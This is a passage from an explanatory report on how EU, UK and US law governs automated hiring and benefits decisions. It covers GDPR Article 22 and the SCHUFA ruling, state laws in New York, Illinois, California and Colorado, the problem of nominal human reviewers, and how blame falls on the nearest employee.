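The same amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, weakened a duty that already applied. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they need only take measures to support that understanding.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

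Until the AI Act's duties begin, the main EU rule on automated decisions at work is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

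In CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court had to decide when a credit score counts as a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

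If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, nobody owed the loan applicant a proper explanation. SCHUFA knew how the score worked but would have had no duty to explain it, and the lender generally could not. The court closed this gap by holding that calculating the score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The ruling also treats Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

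Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, questioned whether a score can count as a decision and noted that the court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. But one of the court's reasons was the risk that, if the score did not count as a decision, both companies would escape the rule even when a bank's employee nearly always follows the score.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the judgment extends Article 22 to companies that supply scores to others. The same reasoning could cover a vendor whose applicant scores employers almost always follow, although the case was not about hiring. The court also set no numerical threshold for "strongly". A score that settles 99% of outcomes surely qualifies, but one that settles 70% might not. The court's concern about circumvention arose from a case with three parties, so an employer that scores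 its own applicants could argue that the ruling does not apply.

The 2018 text of Article 22 still applies, but the EU may change it. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

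### How UK law differs

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed its default rule. Since the relevant provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, a company can generally take significant decisions by software alone if it provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

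A British retailer can therefore reject applicants automatically without having to show, as a German one would, that this is necessary for a contract or that the applicants gave explicit consent. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a token click should not count as meaningful. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but need not follow it, since it came after Britain left the EU.

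### American rules

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit within the year before an employer uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion. The audit must calculate selection-rate ratios by sex and by race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary that includes these ratios and notify candidates who live in the city. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.6, although the published figure might help someone sue under discrimination law.

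Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found 18 reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. The 373 employers for which it found no audit report did not necessarily break the law. Some may have had no such tool, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. An employer can decide for itself that its recruiters give the score less weight than that, and outsiders cannot check. Enforcement was also weak. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but in December 2025 state auditors reported at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

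Illinois regulates the outcome of using AI. HB 3773 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the AI Law Tracker. It forbids employers to use AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use postcodes as a proxy for one. Employers must also give notice that they use AI. Having a human reviewer is not a defence in itself, so adding one helps an employer only if the reviewer makes the results fairer. The law's weakness is that somebody must discover and prove the discrimination, and rejected applicants rarely have the figures to do so.

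One of California's two sets of rules covers employment discrimination and has been in force since 1 October 2025. It clarifies that existing discrimination law applies to automated tools, and it requires employers to keep the relevant records for four years. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to test before anyone complains.

The state's privacy rules apply from 1 January 2027 and cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A covered business must offer people either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. This duty does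 not apply to a tool that only assesses applicants' ability to do the job, if the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. Many rejected applicants will therefore have no right of appeal under these rules.

Colorado's law is broader. It covers tools that guide or assist a decision as well as those that make one, if the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. After an adverse decision, the deployer must describe the tool's role in plain language. The person affected can ask to correct false data, but not a score or an opinion. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates the law to 14 May 2026, when it replaced a 2024 act that never took effect.

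The draft rules of 6 October would add detail on meaningful human review. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, counts that review among the duties with the greatest impact. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of any duty. Colorado's attorney general has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

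Federal attempts to override such state laws have had little direct effect so far. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. A federal bill to override them was stuck in committee in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026). In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier act, and Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended as a result. Zweifel-Keegan, writing six weeks later, still gave 1 January as the deadline, so employers cannot safely assume it will be delayed.

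### How a nominal reviewer avoids a rule

A rule that applies only to "solely automated" decisions is easy for a company to avoid. Suppose an employer's software rejects 1,000 applicants. If the rejections are fully automated, the employer must justify them under one of the exceptions in Article 22, explain them and hear challenges. If a clerk spends ten seconds confirming each one, the work takes less than three hours, and the employer can say that a person decided.

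The applicants may then be worse off than with no reviewer at all, because they have lost the right to demand a careful review without having received one.

Courts and regulators have tried to close this loophole by asking what the person did. EU data protection authorities advised in 2018 that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to drivers whom Uber had cut off for alleged fraud. A lower court had accepted Uber's claim that its staff made the decisions, but the appeal court found that the staff's role had been little more than symbolic.

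This approach is better than counting clicks, but it turns a simple question into a factual dispute. Applicants can seldom investigate it because they have only a rejection email, while the logs are with the employer.

### Meaningful involvement in three hard cases

A manager may approve every score the software gives. As with an agent's requests, a high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Under California's test, what matters is whether she analysed the output and other relevant information. She was involved if she opened each file and agreed with the score, but not if she saw only a name and a number, even if every number was right. Logs of what she opened and how long she spent are useful evidence. The result could still differ under the SCHUFA test, which is based on how strongly the outcome depends on the score. A conscientious manager who agreed with almost every low score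 might find it hard to show that she had not drawn strongly on them.

In the second case, software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reviews the top ten, interviewing some and rejecting others. Her involvement in those ten decisions is meaningful, but no person took part in rejecting the other 990. California's test requires the reviewer to actually analyse the output, so it is not enough that she could have opened any file. On the most natural reading of Article 22, the 990 rejections are also automated.

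A better reply is that recruiters never read every application. Before such software, a recruiter with 1,000 applications might have stopped after the first fifty. That was unfair to the other applicants, but the order in which applications arrived had little to do with age or sex. A software ranking, however, can put the same groups at the bottom every time and at every employer that buys the tool.

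The last case is a benefits officer who has formal authority to override the software but must write a page of reasons each time, and whose overrides count against his monthly target. Article 14 requires that he be able to disregard the output, and Article 26 requires "support" as well as authority, which a regulator could interpret as ruling out such a target. But neither article mentions pay, targets or discipline. In Gaube and colleagues' account, the capacity to intervene depends on both understanding when action is needed and having the control to take it. The officer has less of that control than his job description suggests, because he loses money when he overrides the software.

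Asking for written reasons is still useful because it makes biased overrides easier to find. Some American judges, for example, overrode risk scores more harshly for Black defendants. An employer can also ask for reasons on a random sample of approvals, so that agreeing with the software is no longer the easy option, and exclude overrides from the target.

### Answering for an accurate tool

All these rules would matter less if the tools were nearly perfect. If a screening tool were right about 999 applicants in 1,000 and no recruiter did as well, a reviewer would probably add more errors than she removed. But the argument that someone must be answerable for each decision would still apply.

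Without reasons, a rejected applicant cannot tell a correct rejection from a mistaken one. Accuracy also measures only how well software predicts a chosen outcome, so a high test score does not show that the choice was fair. If an employer sets software to find people who will stay for ten years, it may do so very accurately and reject most applicants over 60. The applicant is entitled to ask whoever chose that aim to defend it.

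Even so, nobody has to read every output. After a decision, an organisation can give reasons, hear objections and change the result for those who ask. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's false answer even though no employee had approved it. The manager who chose the ten-year aim is best placed to defend it, and a clerk who confirms scores has no say in it.

### Blame for the nearest employee

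Putting a person in the loop can also shift blame to someone with little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

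In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the employee paid to watch the car and take over, had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for weak safety management and for failing to guard against complacency in operators. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

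The safety driver was partly to blame, because watching the road was her job. But decades of research had shown that people are bad at monitoring reliable automation, and Uber had chosen to have one person do it alone for hours. An employee who approves 100 requests a day from an AI agent has the same kind of job, usually with less at stake.

A company that uses an AI tool at work is normally legally liable when the tool fails. Article 26 of the EU AI Act puts its duties on the deployer, and the GDPR puts them on the organisation that controls the data. These rules do little to protect the reviewer inside the company. Articles 14 and 26 do not stop an employer from giving a reviewer one minute per file and then disciplining her for missing an error. Vendors can also blame their customers. Workday's defence in the *Mobley* case rests partly on the claim that employers keep full control, although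 an employer may be unable to inspect the model that produced a biased score.

Some reviewers deserve blame despite this objection. The lawyers whom courts fined for invented citations had the sources, the authority and usually the time to check, and they signed their names to say that they had. But it would be unfair to blame a recruiter for a disparity that appears only across thousands of applications she never saw. Responsibility should go to whoever could have prevented the failure with reasonable effort. For a biased ranking, that means the vendor that trained the tool and the employer that kept using it without checking the results.

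### Review compared with other duties

Lawmakers who want to prevent harm have several duties to choose from, and each finds different failures.

| Duty | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each output | A wrong fact, if the reviewer has the source | Bias across many decisions |
| Testing before use | High error rates and gaps between groups | Problems that begin after launch |
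| Regular audit of results | Gaps between groups in real use | The reason one person lost out |
| Explanation to the person | False data about that person | Unfair weight given to true data |
| Appeal | Individual mistakes and missing context | People who never appeal |

Testing and audits work best against bias, but they need data that many employers lack. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act help by letting deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary and under safeguards. New York's experience suggests that an audit law also needs a regulator that looks for missing audits, and coverage rules that don't let employers decide privately whether the law applies to them.

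A right to an explanation is useful mainly because it makes an appeal possible. According to *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by a high-risk system's output the right to learn the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, though not Article 86, so the right may have little effect before December 2027.

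Appeals direct the reviewer to cases that are more likely to be mistakes. In the résumé example from the start, the tool rejected 724 people, 24 of them wrongly. Suppose 40% of those 24 appeal, and 10% of the other 700. The reviewer then has about 80 files, of which one in eight is a mistake, compared with one in 30 among all the rejections. Unlike the tool, she also has the applicant's account of what it got wrong. Reviewing appeals is therefore a better use of her time than confirming scores, provided she can overturn the result and did not make the first decision herself.

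About 14 of the 24 would never appeal, and people who do not know that software rejected them have little reason to. All 24 belong to group B, so an audit would reveal the pattern even if none of them complained. The employer could then reopen the whole group's applications.
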